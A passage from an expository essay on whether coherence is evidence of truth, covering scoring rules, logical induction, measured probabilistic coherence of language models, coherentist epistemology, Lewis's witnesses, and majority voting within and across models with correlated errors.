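Coherent pairs all have the same sum, but accuracy gives the model a reason to choose 50/50 over the others. Switching from 60/60 to 60/40 would be a gamble, because the error score would be 0.32 if the bill passes and 0.72 if it fails. Only coherent pairs between about 49/51 and 51/49 beat 60/60 in both cases.

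The guaranteed gain is small, though, and a coherent forecast can still be far from the truth. A forecast of 90/10 scores 0.02 if the bill passes and 1.62 if it fails. Because it is coherent, no other forecast is sure to beat it, but if the bill fails it does about three times as badly as the incoherent 60/60.

The choice of repair can depend on how we measure error. Suppose a model gives 90% to "passes" and 30% to "fails". By squared error, the nearest coherent forecast is 80/20. By the logarithmic rule, which punishes confident mistakes much more heavily, it is about 82/18. There is no basis in the original two numbers for choosing one rule over the other.

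The calculation also relied on exactly one of the two statements being true. If the statements were "the bill passes" and "the minister resigns", probabilities of 60% each would be coherent. The theorem of Predd and colleagues takes as given which combinations of true and false statements are possible. A trained model may lack information about how two less familiar statements are related, and then it cannot find the inconsistency.

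Working out which mathematical statements exclude each other can be as hard as any other problem in mathematics. Ordinary probability theory does not account for this difficulty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, a coherent reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, however long the calculation would take. A reasoner with limited time will not be fully coherent by this standard, but it might become more coherent by thinking for longer.

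### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, designed an algorithm that does this. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, and the set-up has four parts:

1. **Prices.** Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for sentences in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents is a probability of 75%.
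2. **Theorems.** A separate procedure adds to a list of proved theorems. On day n the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
3. **Traders.** A trader is a program that reads the prices and issues orders to buy and sell. Its computing time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change smoothly with the prices, so it cannot jump from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.
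4. **Exploitation.** Each day we value a trader's holdings in every way that the list of theorems still allows. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit and its possible gains do not.

The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader exploits its prices. Suppose the reasoner always prices both Gödel's sentence G and its negation at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each every day for a total of $1.20 and will owe only $1, whichever sentence is true. The trader's gain grows by 20 cents a day without limit, although PA never proves either sentence. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep these prices.

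The algorithm simulates the traders, so they are not outsiders. Because a trader's orders vary smoothly with prices, there are always prices at which it neither buys nor sells. The algorithm merges the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which this combined trader has no profitable trade.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every price eventually settles, because otherwise a trader could keep buying when the price was low and selling when it was high. Similar arguments show that the settled prices obey the probability axioms, with theorems priced at $1 and refutable sentences at $0.

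A program could eventually get the theorems right by pricing every sentence at zero and raising a sentence to $1 when it found a proof. A logical inductor can do better by noticing patterns before the proofs arrive. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although PA cannot prove this in general. Proving it for input n means running the program, which may take far more than n days. The inductor still learns to give, by day n, a probability close to 1 to the statement that the output for input n will be 0, 1 or 2. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas after verifying enough of them, even when he could not yet prove the latest ones.

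An inductor similarly comes to give a probability near 1 to the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length, even when that length is far beyond what it could search. Its probability for Con(PA), which covers all lengths at once, stays strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a program that presumed every theory consistent until someone refuted it would do as well on PA. They therefore prove that an inductor also learns to give a low probability to the consistency of inconsistent theories that a program can list quickly, even when the shortest contradictions are very long.

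The inductor also learns to rely on its later probabilities. If we ask it today how likely a sentence is, given that it will later assign that sentence a probability above 95%, its answer will in the long run be at least about 95%, even if its present probability without that condition is low. It also learns not to expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction, because a trader could profit from a foreseeable price rise by buying now.

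This self-trust goes beyond the reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors because the inductor expects its later probabilities to be accurate, whereas a wildly inaccurate P could satisfy the reflection principle. Löb's theorem does not rule out this trust, since it is approximate and concerns probabilities, not proofs. The exception is sentences such as "the price of this sentence on day n will be below 50 cents", whose prices approach 50 cents, much as P(G) had to be ½ in the earlier result. If the inductor assumes that the later price will be 50 cents or more, it concludes that the sentence is false, however high that price is.

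All these results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". We could replace the first billion days of prices with nonsense and the reasoner would still count as a logical inductor, because the definition doesn't constrain prices over any finite stretch of time. On any particular day, the reasoner may give 60%, or even 100%, to each of two statements that can't both be true.

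### Whether the theorems are outside input

A logical inductor can become coherent without outside input once it has started. It receives new theorems every day, but a program with the axioms and rules of PA can produce them, and we can make that program part of the reasoner. The axioms and rules are past input, like a language model's weights.

If mathematicians supply the theorems instead, the theorems are outside input, but they only save the reasoner time, because the axioms already imply them. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can discover a digit of π by thought alone, but not the result of an unseen coin toss.

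Logical induction therefore shows that an incoherent system can become coherent without fresh input, at least for mathematics and in the limit. It works only if the list of theorems is independent of the prices. If the reasoner added a sentence to the list whenever its price was high, a trader who bet against a false sentence on the list could never profit, because every valuation consistent with the list would treat the sentence as true. Keeping proofs separate from guesses partly replaces an outside checker.

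The axioms must also be consistent. If the list ever contains a contradiction, there is no possible way to value a trader's holdings, so no trader counts as exploiting the market and any prices satisfy the definition. By the second incompleteness theorem, the reasoner cannot prove from the same axioms that the list will never contain a contradiction, so it can become coherent but cannot certify that it will.

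### How coherent language models are

Language models have no list of theorems to correct them against, and researchers measure their coherence by asking logically related questions in separate sessions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about future events and tested whether models' answers followed ten rules. One rule is that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to one, and another is that two wordings of the same question must get the same probability. They counted a failure whenever the answers were roughly as inconsistent as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its denial, or worse. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the checks on claims and their denials and 56% of the checks on rewordings.

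Newer models do much better on simple rules. *OptimismBench* (2026) includes 50 English-language items that test whether a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never made this mistake, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made it on 5% of items and Mistral Large on 10%. Psychology textbooks discuss the mistake at length, so the models may have learned to avoid it from past input. The same five models failed 28% to 33% of the 96 items that test whether probabilities change in the right direction as the size of a cause changes. *OptimismBench* groups these failures with violations of the probability axioms, but the axioms alone do not determine how the size of a cause affects an outcome. Some of the failures may therefore be due to ignorance rather than incoherence.

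The score also depends on how a researcher obtains the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* compares Jev, a model that outputs probabilities for decisions directly, with the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B on the same questions. Jev's violation of the rule about a claim and its denial was 0.064. Qwen's was 0.122 when it stated its probabilities in words and 0.293 when the researchers took them from its probabilities for the first token of its answer. Jev was still incoherent elsewhere, since its probabilities for three alternatives that covered every possibility added up to about 1.14.

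*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether estimates of a model's conditional beliefs satisfy four inequalities exactly and simultaneously. The pass rate was at most 0.206% for every combination of model and subject. This rate is a poor measure of how large the errors are, because even a tiny error counts as a failure.

Potash separated two sources of error that call for different repairs. Some gaps between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other probabilities come from random variation in its responses to different wordings. Others persist in every wording. Potash asked part of the test in three wordings and measured gaps in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. For GLM the persistent part was only 0.11,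 and may have been zero, so averaging several answers would remove most of the incoherence. For Gemini the persistent part was 0.28, and asking again would not help. (The persistent part can exceed the average gap because its calculation gives more weight to large errors.)

Thinking for longer did not help either. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the most coherent models in Potash's study, used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer. DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and came third. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared different wordings of the same question put to the same model. The wordings that produced more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers. A logical inductor gains from extra time because it checks its prices against new theorems and a growing set of traders. A model that reasons about one question at a time doesn't have to compare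 its answer with those it would give to the other questions.

### Coherence of preferences

Incoherent preferences can also guarantee a loss. Suppose someone holding juice prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. They pay a cent to exchange the juice for coffee, another to exchange the coffee for tea, and a third to exchange the tea for juice. They now have the same drink as before and three cents less.

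*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, examines whether language models' preferences form cycles. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the choices formed a cycle. Larger models had fewer cycles, and their choices were more decisive and more stable across variations of the same comparison. The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and the fit was better for larger language models. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) explains that they used a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each outcome as varying randomly around an average, so that close calls can go either way.

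The result does not settle whether models have values. The later stress tests that Andrews cites are one reason for caution. Another is that a low rate of cycles is weak evidence on its own. A model that chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, so a lower rate is better than chance. But a model that always chose the outcome that came first in the alphabet would produce no cycles and fit a utility function perfectly, and this would not show that it valued the outcomes it chose.

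The finding is also about differences between models, not about any model repairing itself. Larger models usually learn from more text, so their coherence may come from past input. A model that found it preferred coffee to juice, juice to tea, and tea to coffee could remove the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences. If it chose coffee over juice 90% of the time and juice over tea only 55% of the time, reversing the weakest preference seems sensible. If all three preferences are equally strong, the cycle gives no reason to reverse one instead of another.

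### Correcting a forecaster with its own answers

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that repairs its own probabilities. Given a question, it writes a related one, such as its negation, and puts both to the same language model. It then calculates the coherent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the one for the original question. They could repeat the process on the repaired answers.

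The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini after four rounds on questions drawn from news articles. The violation scores measure a bettor's guaranteed profit. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Rule used for the repair | Violation of that rule, before and after | Average violation of all ten rules | Brier score |
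|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| A claim and its denial add up to one | 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Two wordings get the same probability | 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Both of these rules | 0.036 to 0.003 and 0.013 to 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| A probability equals the average implied by its conditional probabilities | 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair made the model's forecasts more coherent by the rule used for that repair. Repairing forecasts for claims against forecasts for their denials made the forecasts less coherent overall and less accurate. The rule about conditional probabilities, which Potash also tested, gave the best results for overall coherence and accuracy, but the gain in accuracy was small. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy or coherence as measured by other rules.

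This is consistent with the theorem that some coherent forecast always beats an incoherent one, because the theorem is about total error across all the related statements. Suppose a model gives 80% to "the bill passes" and 60% to "the bill fails", and we repair this to 60/40, the nearest coherent forecast by squared error. If the bill passes, the total error falls from 0.40 to 0.32, but the error for "passes" rises from 0.04 to 0.16, because the repair spreads error from the worse answer to the better one. If GPT-4o-mini is worse at forecasting denials than original claims, mixing the two would explain the decline in accuracy.

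One round of averaging does not always remove the conflict. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. Averaging each answer with the next gives about 55% and 65% for the first two, which still disagree. Repeating the process helps, but it is expensive. Paleka and colleagues calculated that using all ten rules would take 49 calls to a language model per question. Four levels of repetition would take 49⁴, or nearly six million, calls and cost about $2,500 per question, even with GPT-4o-mini.

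Across different forecasters, the more coherent ones did tend to be more accurate. On the questions from prediction markets, violations of the rule linking "P and Q" to the probability of Q given P correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues attribute this partly to better models being better at both. Making a weak forecaster more coherent does not give it the knowledge that makes a strong forecaster coherent and accurate. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would perfectly satisfy seven of the ten rules, including the one about denials.

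A simpler repair is to replace the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other probabilities. This closes the gap that Potash measured, but the gap does not show which answer to keep, and whether the replacement improves accuracy depends on the model. On the items where Gemini 3.8 Flash was most incoherent, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. The equivalent figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 28%. Across all test items, the implied answer was closer less than half the time for every model.

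In one case, an internal repair would have produced the right answer, because the model's answers to other questions implied it. Potash gave the models a table of 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some fast, and asked how likely a randomly chosen battery was to keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35%, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. Most of those came from the older line, whose batteries did better under slow charging, so the figure was too high for batteries in general. In separate sessions, DeepSeek correctly gave the share of batteries from each line (54% and 46%) and the success rate of slow charging for each (about 79% and 39%). These answers imply 0.54 × 0.79 + 0.46 × 0.39, or about 60.5% using the unrounded figures, which is correct.

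### Training on a model's own deductions

The repairs described so far change a model's answers but not its weights. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024), by Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues, is an early attempt to change the weights. It aims to make the statements to which a model gives high probability compatible with one another, and to make the model also give high probability to whatever follows from each of them.

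Training a model to believe everything that follows from its likely beliefs taken together can conflict with probabilistic coherence. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, a coherent forecaster gives each ticket a 99% chance of losing. But "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on together imply that every ticket loses, which is impossible. A model trained this way would have to give up some of its correct probabilities.

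The method starts with seed documents. The model writes further statements that these documents imply or contradict, and training then favours statements that fit together. The seeds may be facts from a trusted source or new information from a user, both of which are outside input. They may also be text the model wrote itself, in which case the model supplies both the premises and the deductions.

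One of the examples starts from the false statement that country music originated in the United Kingdom. The model derives from this that the UK is famous for country music. Training on these two statements alone would make the model more coherent and less accurate. The model can reject the first statement only if it already gives more weight to something that conflicts with it, such as the statement that country music began in the American South. If it has learned nothing that conflicts, deduction will only lead it to more false statements that agree with the first.

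## When agreement is evidence of truth

Each of the two false statements in the country music example would be some reason to believe the other. The claim about evidence of truth mostly concerns this kind of coherence, in which beliefs support one another or different sources give the same answer.

### The isolation objection

Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by belonging to a system whose parts support one another well enough. It answers an old puzzle. If every belief needs a reason, and every reason is another belief, then the reasons either go on forever, run in a circle or stop at a belief that has no reason. Coherentists deny that reasons have to form a chain. They hold that justification belongs first to the whole system, and that each belief is justified by contributing to the system's coherence.

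A good detective novel has this sort of coherence. Every clue fits, but the fit is no evidence that anyone committed a murder. This illustrates the isolation objection, which says that if coherence is only a relation among beliefs, a highly coherent system may have no connection with the facts. A related objection is that there are too many coherent systems. The novelist could change the murderer and adjust the clues, and the new version would be just as coherent, though at most one version could be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most if not all influential coherentists try to escape these objections by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience.

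In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour required a system of beliefs to treat many kinds of "cognitively spontaneous" belief as reliable. These are beliefs that occur to us without our choosing or inferring them, as when you look up and find yourself believing that there is a red book on the desk. A person who meets this requirement keeps acquiring beliefs that could upset the rest of the system. If the system stays coherent for a long time anyway, BonJour argued, the best explanation is that its beliefs are roughly true.

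The requirement is about how a system treats its spontaneous beliefs, and a person in a long and orderly dream would also meet it. BonJour thought such possibilities less likely than the ordinary explanation, but that judgment needs its own defence. A second difficulty is that people must know what they believe in order to check that their beliefs cohere, and in 1985 BonJour presumed that they are roughly right about this. He later abandoned coherentism and defended foundationalism, the view that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. Even his original theory is little help to someone who thinks that a system can do without outside input, because in an ordinary life the spontaneous beliefs are the outside input.

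Donald Davidson tried to answer the objection without giving any beliefs a special role. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), he held that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, so experience causes beliefs but does not justify them. He then argued that beliefs are by their nature mostly true. To find out what speakers believe, an interpreter has to connect their words with whatever usually prompts them. If someone says "pluie" only when it rains, an interpreter who took the word to mean "sunshine" would have to conclude that the speaker is always wrong about the weather, when in fact the interpreter has misunderstood the word. Davidson thought the same holds for beliefs in general, so nobody could be wrong about nearly everything, and a belief that coheres with most of a person's other beliefs is probably true.

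This allows many local errors. Someone with thousands of true beliefs about music can still be wrong about where country music began, and about everything they deduce from that. Like Davidson's argument about triangulation, this argument requires outside input, but past input is enough.

John McDowell raises a deeper objection in *Mind and World* (1994). He argues that if experience never gives us a reason to believe anything, thinking becomes a "frictionless spinning in a void", and it is hard to see how it could be about the world at all. Davidson's argument that most of our beliefs are true doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes that those beliefs already have content. On his approach, a brain in a vat that receives all its signals from a computer may turn out to have mostly true beliefs about the computer. But this makes the beliefs true by changing what they are about, which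 would hardly reassure a brain that thought it was walking in a park.

### Lewis's witnesses

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may be weak evidence by itself, but together they can make the story very probable, because the witnesses would be unlikely to agree on it if it were false.

Suppose a claim A is as likely to be true as false, and each witness asserts A with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. The odds on A start at 1 to 1, and each independent report multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After one report the odds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6. After two they are 2.25 to 1, or about 0.69, and after ten they are nearly 58 to 1, or about 0.98. The table compares these witnesses with three other groups.

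| Witnesses who all assert A | One | Two | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.6 if true and 0.4 if false | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| The same, but the others copy the first | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Independent, 0.5 either way | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Independent, 0.4 if true and 0.6 if false | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In all four rows the witnesses agree perfectly. Someone who knew only that they agreed could not tell whether A was almost certainly true, almost certainly false or no more likely than before.

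Agreement is stronger evidence of truth when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose that any of 1,000 people could have committed a crime, and that each witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise names one of the others at random. A single accusation is right only 10% of the time. But if two independent witnesses name the same person, the probability of guilt is 92.5%, because two mistaken witnesses would seldom pick the same innocent person. This depends on the mistakes being random. If half of the mistaken witnesses accuse the butler because he looks suspicious, agreement on the butler is evidence that he is innocent. A witness would accuse him 10% of the time if he were guilty and about 45% of the time if he were not.

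BonJour used Lewis's example to argue for a stronger claim, that if the witnesses are independent, "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required" for their agreement to support the story. Lewis had denied this, and on the usual assumptions he was right. Suppose each witness is as likely to assert A when it is false as when it is true, and that once we know whether A is true, knowing one witness's report doesn't help us predict the other's. Then each report multiplies the odds of A by one, and the two together leave the odds unchanged. On these assumptions, agreement supports A only if the individual reports already have some credibility. Michael Huemer gave the first proof along these lines in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general one in 2002.

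Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, defends BonJour by reading him as saying that a report lacks credibility if it leaves the claim with a probability of 50%, whatever the probability was before. The proof does not apply to such reports. With 1,000 suspects, however, a report that makes one suspect's guilt 50% likely has raised it from 0.1%, and Lewis would call that witness very credible.

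### Changing the independence assumption

The proof requires a strict kind of independence, which can fail even when no witness copies another. Suppose there are three equally likely suspects and two witnesses from the same gang. With probability one third, the gang is honest and both witnesses name the culprit. Otherwise, each witness separately picks one of the two innocent suspects at random. A single accusation is not evidence of guilt, because a witness is equally likely to name a suspect who is guilty and one who is innocent. But if both witnesses name the same person, that is evidence that the gang is honest, because liars would agree only half the time. The probability that the person they name is guilty therefore rises from one third to one half.

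So two reports that are worthless individually can be evidence when they agree. This depends on our assumption that the liars did not coordinate. If they had chosen a scapegoat beforehand, they would always agree, just as truthful witnesses do, and the probability of guilt would stay at one third.

Huemer came to think that his proof used the wrong definitions. By 2011 he preferred to call witnesses independent if, once the first has asserted A, the second is more likely to assert it when A is true than when A is false. He also weakened the condition that the reports have no credibility of their own. It now requires only that the first report makes no difference if the second witness does not back it up. He showed that both conditions can hold while agreement raises the probability of A.

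This shows that BonJour's position is consistent, but not that agreement must raise the probability whenever the two conditions hold. The new conditions also imply that the first report has some credibility on its own. The second witness will either back up that report or not. If backing would make A more probable than it was before either report, and a lack of backing would leave A only as probable as it was then, the first report must already have raised the probability a little. Lewis could therefore accept everything in Huemer's example.

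### Whether more coherence means more truth

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that, on any measure of coherence, more coherent stories are not always likelier to be true, even when the witnesses are independent, each has some credibility, and other things are equal. Olsson proved a similar theorem in 2005. Both theorems are about measures that depend only on how probable the contents of the reports are, separately and in combination.

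A simple case illustrates Olsson's proof. Two witnesses each have some chance of knowing the culprit and otherwise name a suspect at random. The table shows how likely a suspect is to be guilty if both witnesses name that person.

| Chance that a witness knows | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Agreement on one suspect out of ten is more striking than agreement on one out of two, so some measures count it as more coherent. The more striking agreement is also more likely to be right if the witnesses are well informed, but less likely if they are badly informed, because the accusation was so improbable to begin with. A measure based only on what the witnesses assert must rank the two agreements the same way however well informed the witnesses are. Its ranking will therefore be wrong for either the well-informed or the badly informed witnesses,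 unless it treats all pairs of agreeing witnesses as equally coherent, however surprising their agreement.

Bovens and Hartmann allow less to vary by comparing two sets of three statements that have the same initial probability and are reported by equally reliable witnesses. Which set is more likely to be true after the reports still depends on how reliable the witnesses are.

The theorems rule out a guarantee, but coherence may still be a useful rule of thumb. The encyclopedia entry describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost every established measure of coherence, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one. Incoherence is also still a good reason to look for a mistake. But judging how much evidence a particular agreement provides requires knowing how reliable the sources are and how their errors are related, and neither is part of what the sources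 assert.

### Votes among one model's answers

A language model usually chooses tokens at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time, and its answers can be compared like those of many witnesses. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and other researchers at Google proposed self-consistency, a method that samples several chains of reasoning for each problem and returns the most common final answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which reviews later work on the method's limits, notes that self-consistency brought substantial gains over always choosing the most probable next token.

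Voting helps on a question when the model gives the right answer more often than any other. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority of 11 samples is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same majorities are right about 25% and 2% of the time. With more possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across many answers.

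Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude in *When More Sampling Hurts* that voting settles on the model's most common answer. As the number of samples grows, accuracy on a test levels off at the share of questions for which that answer is right, while the chance that at least one sample is correct keeps rising. An exact checker could pick out a correct answer that voting misses because it is not the most common one.

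Samples from separate sessions do not copy one another, but they all come from the same weights, so a misreading that the weights make likely can affect every one of them. Ten samples are good evidence of how the model tends to answer, and can expose a random slip in one of them, but they are much weaker evidence that those answers are right. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a test of Google's Gemini on questions about what a video implied but did not show directly. A vote among three runs scored 77.4, while a single ordinary call scored 78.5. When Gemini was wrong, two or more runs often shared the same misreading, such as counting one object twice because it appeared in two shots.

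In other set-ups, the answers are closer to being copies of one another. Some systems save computing time by checking a model's provisional answer at several points in its reasoning and stopping when the answer no longer changes. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) objects that these answers come from mostly the same reasoning, so their agreement shows only that the answer has not changed along one line of reasoning. Models that talk to one another before answering are not independent either. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that groups of small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, sometimes confidently agreed on false claims.

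Voting can raise a model's average score while lowering its chance of answering most questions correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 samples per question from two small, older models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with taking a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. If a model is right on one sample in ten, a large vote lowers its chance of being correct from 10% to almost zero. Losses like this were more common than gains, but some gains were as large as 66 or 70 percentage points.

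Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether larger majorities are right more often, using 265,000 samples, 50 for each run of a question. They were in every comparison, but the relation was weak, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples on a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but were no more accurate. The runs came from a university course whose participants did not record the exact model versions, so the figures are approximate. Ding repeated the comparison between the two models on 48 questions, using known versions, and again found more agreement without more accuracy.

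These models answered without the long reasoning that newer ones are trained to do. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of such reasoning by using Qwen3 models, whose reasoning users can switch on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons. For example, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a mathematics test. By itself, this makes voting less useful, because matching wrong answers are harder to outvote.

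But reasoning also made the models right more often. Across the ten comparisons, the share of questions they got right in fewer than half of their samples fell from an average of 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, on eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote.

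The errors that remain are hard to find without outside input. Althoubi describes a 2025 study by Tan and others that examined questions on which all fifteen of a model's samples gave the same wrong answer. A standard method that looks for disagreement among samples did slightly worse than chance at spotting these errors.

### Votes from different models

Asking different models should help if they make different mistakes. To measure how different the mistakes are, researchers use a formula from survey statistics. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are worth about

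n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation they are worth n, and with perfect correlation they are worth one. However many judges we add, the total never exceeds 1/ρ. The formula is exact for estimating an average from correlated observations, and it is only a rough guide to how often a majority will be right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on a panel of 21 model-prompt combinations that checked product descriptions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels.

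| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, combinations of models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time. If the models had made their errors independently, the vote should have been right about 94% of the time, allowing for some items being harder than others. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others. Some of the shared errors may be due more to the task than to the models, since people also disagree about many of these sentences.

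The three frontier models were each right about 92% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Shared errors were 7.7 times as common as they would be if the models erred independently. Frontier judges from different providers had about the same average error correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models had with one another (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was much lower (0.07). Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than that of the three frontier models alone, because the small models were wrong much more often.

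Mislabelled items could account for some of the correlation among the best models, because three good judges who all reject a wrong label would appear to share an error. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed the result for their ten weaker judges, but such errors would have a larger effect on the result for judges who are wrong only 8% of the time.

Shared mistakes are common outside judging tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

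Random choice may be too low a baseline, since some wrong options tempt nearly everyone, as the butler tempted the mistaken witnesses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair of models agrees on a wrong option with how often other models choose it. This helps explain why two models are alike, but for someone counting votes, it makes little difference whether models agree on a wrong answer because of their training or because the answer is tempting.

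A group can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Voting across models has produced better results. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took twelve answers to each problem from one strong model, Qwen3-235B, and used agreement with other models to choose among them. This beat choosing Qwen's most common answer on all seven tests, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The paper attributes the gain to errors being less correlated across models than within one. The panel in *SynthAVE* also beat each of its members, although its 21 votes were worth fewer than three independent ones. *When Does Overriding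 the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) suggests caution about such gains. Adding a stronger model could improve on a weaker model's majority vote, but the comparisons did not show that this was better than using the stronger model alone.

Another model's vote is outside input to the model that produced the original answers, and its value depends on how much the two models' errors differ. Researchers measure this by comparing both models' answers with correct ones, so Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. They also suggest using this set to choose the voting method before applying it to new data. The trusted set can be much smaller than the set of questions being voted on, but its labels must come from a source other than the vote.

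## Using oneself to check one's own reliability

A system with no trusted examples might still try to measure its accuracy from its own record. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who does this with her car's fuel gauge. She has never checked the gauge and has no reason to think it reliable or unreliable, though in fact it works well. One morning it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full, notes that the reading matches the tank's contents, and counts one success. She does this every day, whatever the gauge reads. After some weeks she has counted many successes and no failures, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

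### What is wrong with Roxanne's record

Roxanne knows how much is in the tank only from the gauge, so she is comparing each reading with itself. A broken gauge would have produced the same perfect record. In the terms used for Lewis's witnesses, the record multiplies the gauge's odds of being reliable by one, which leaves them unchanged.

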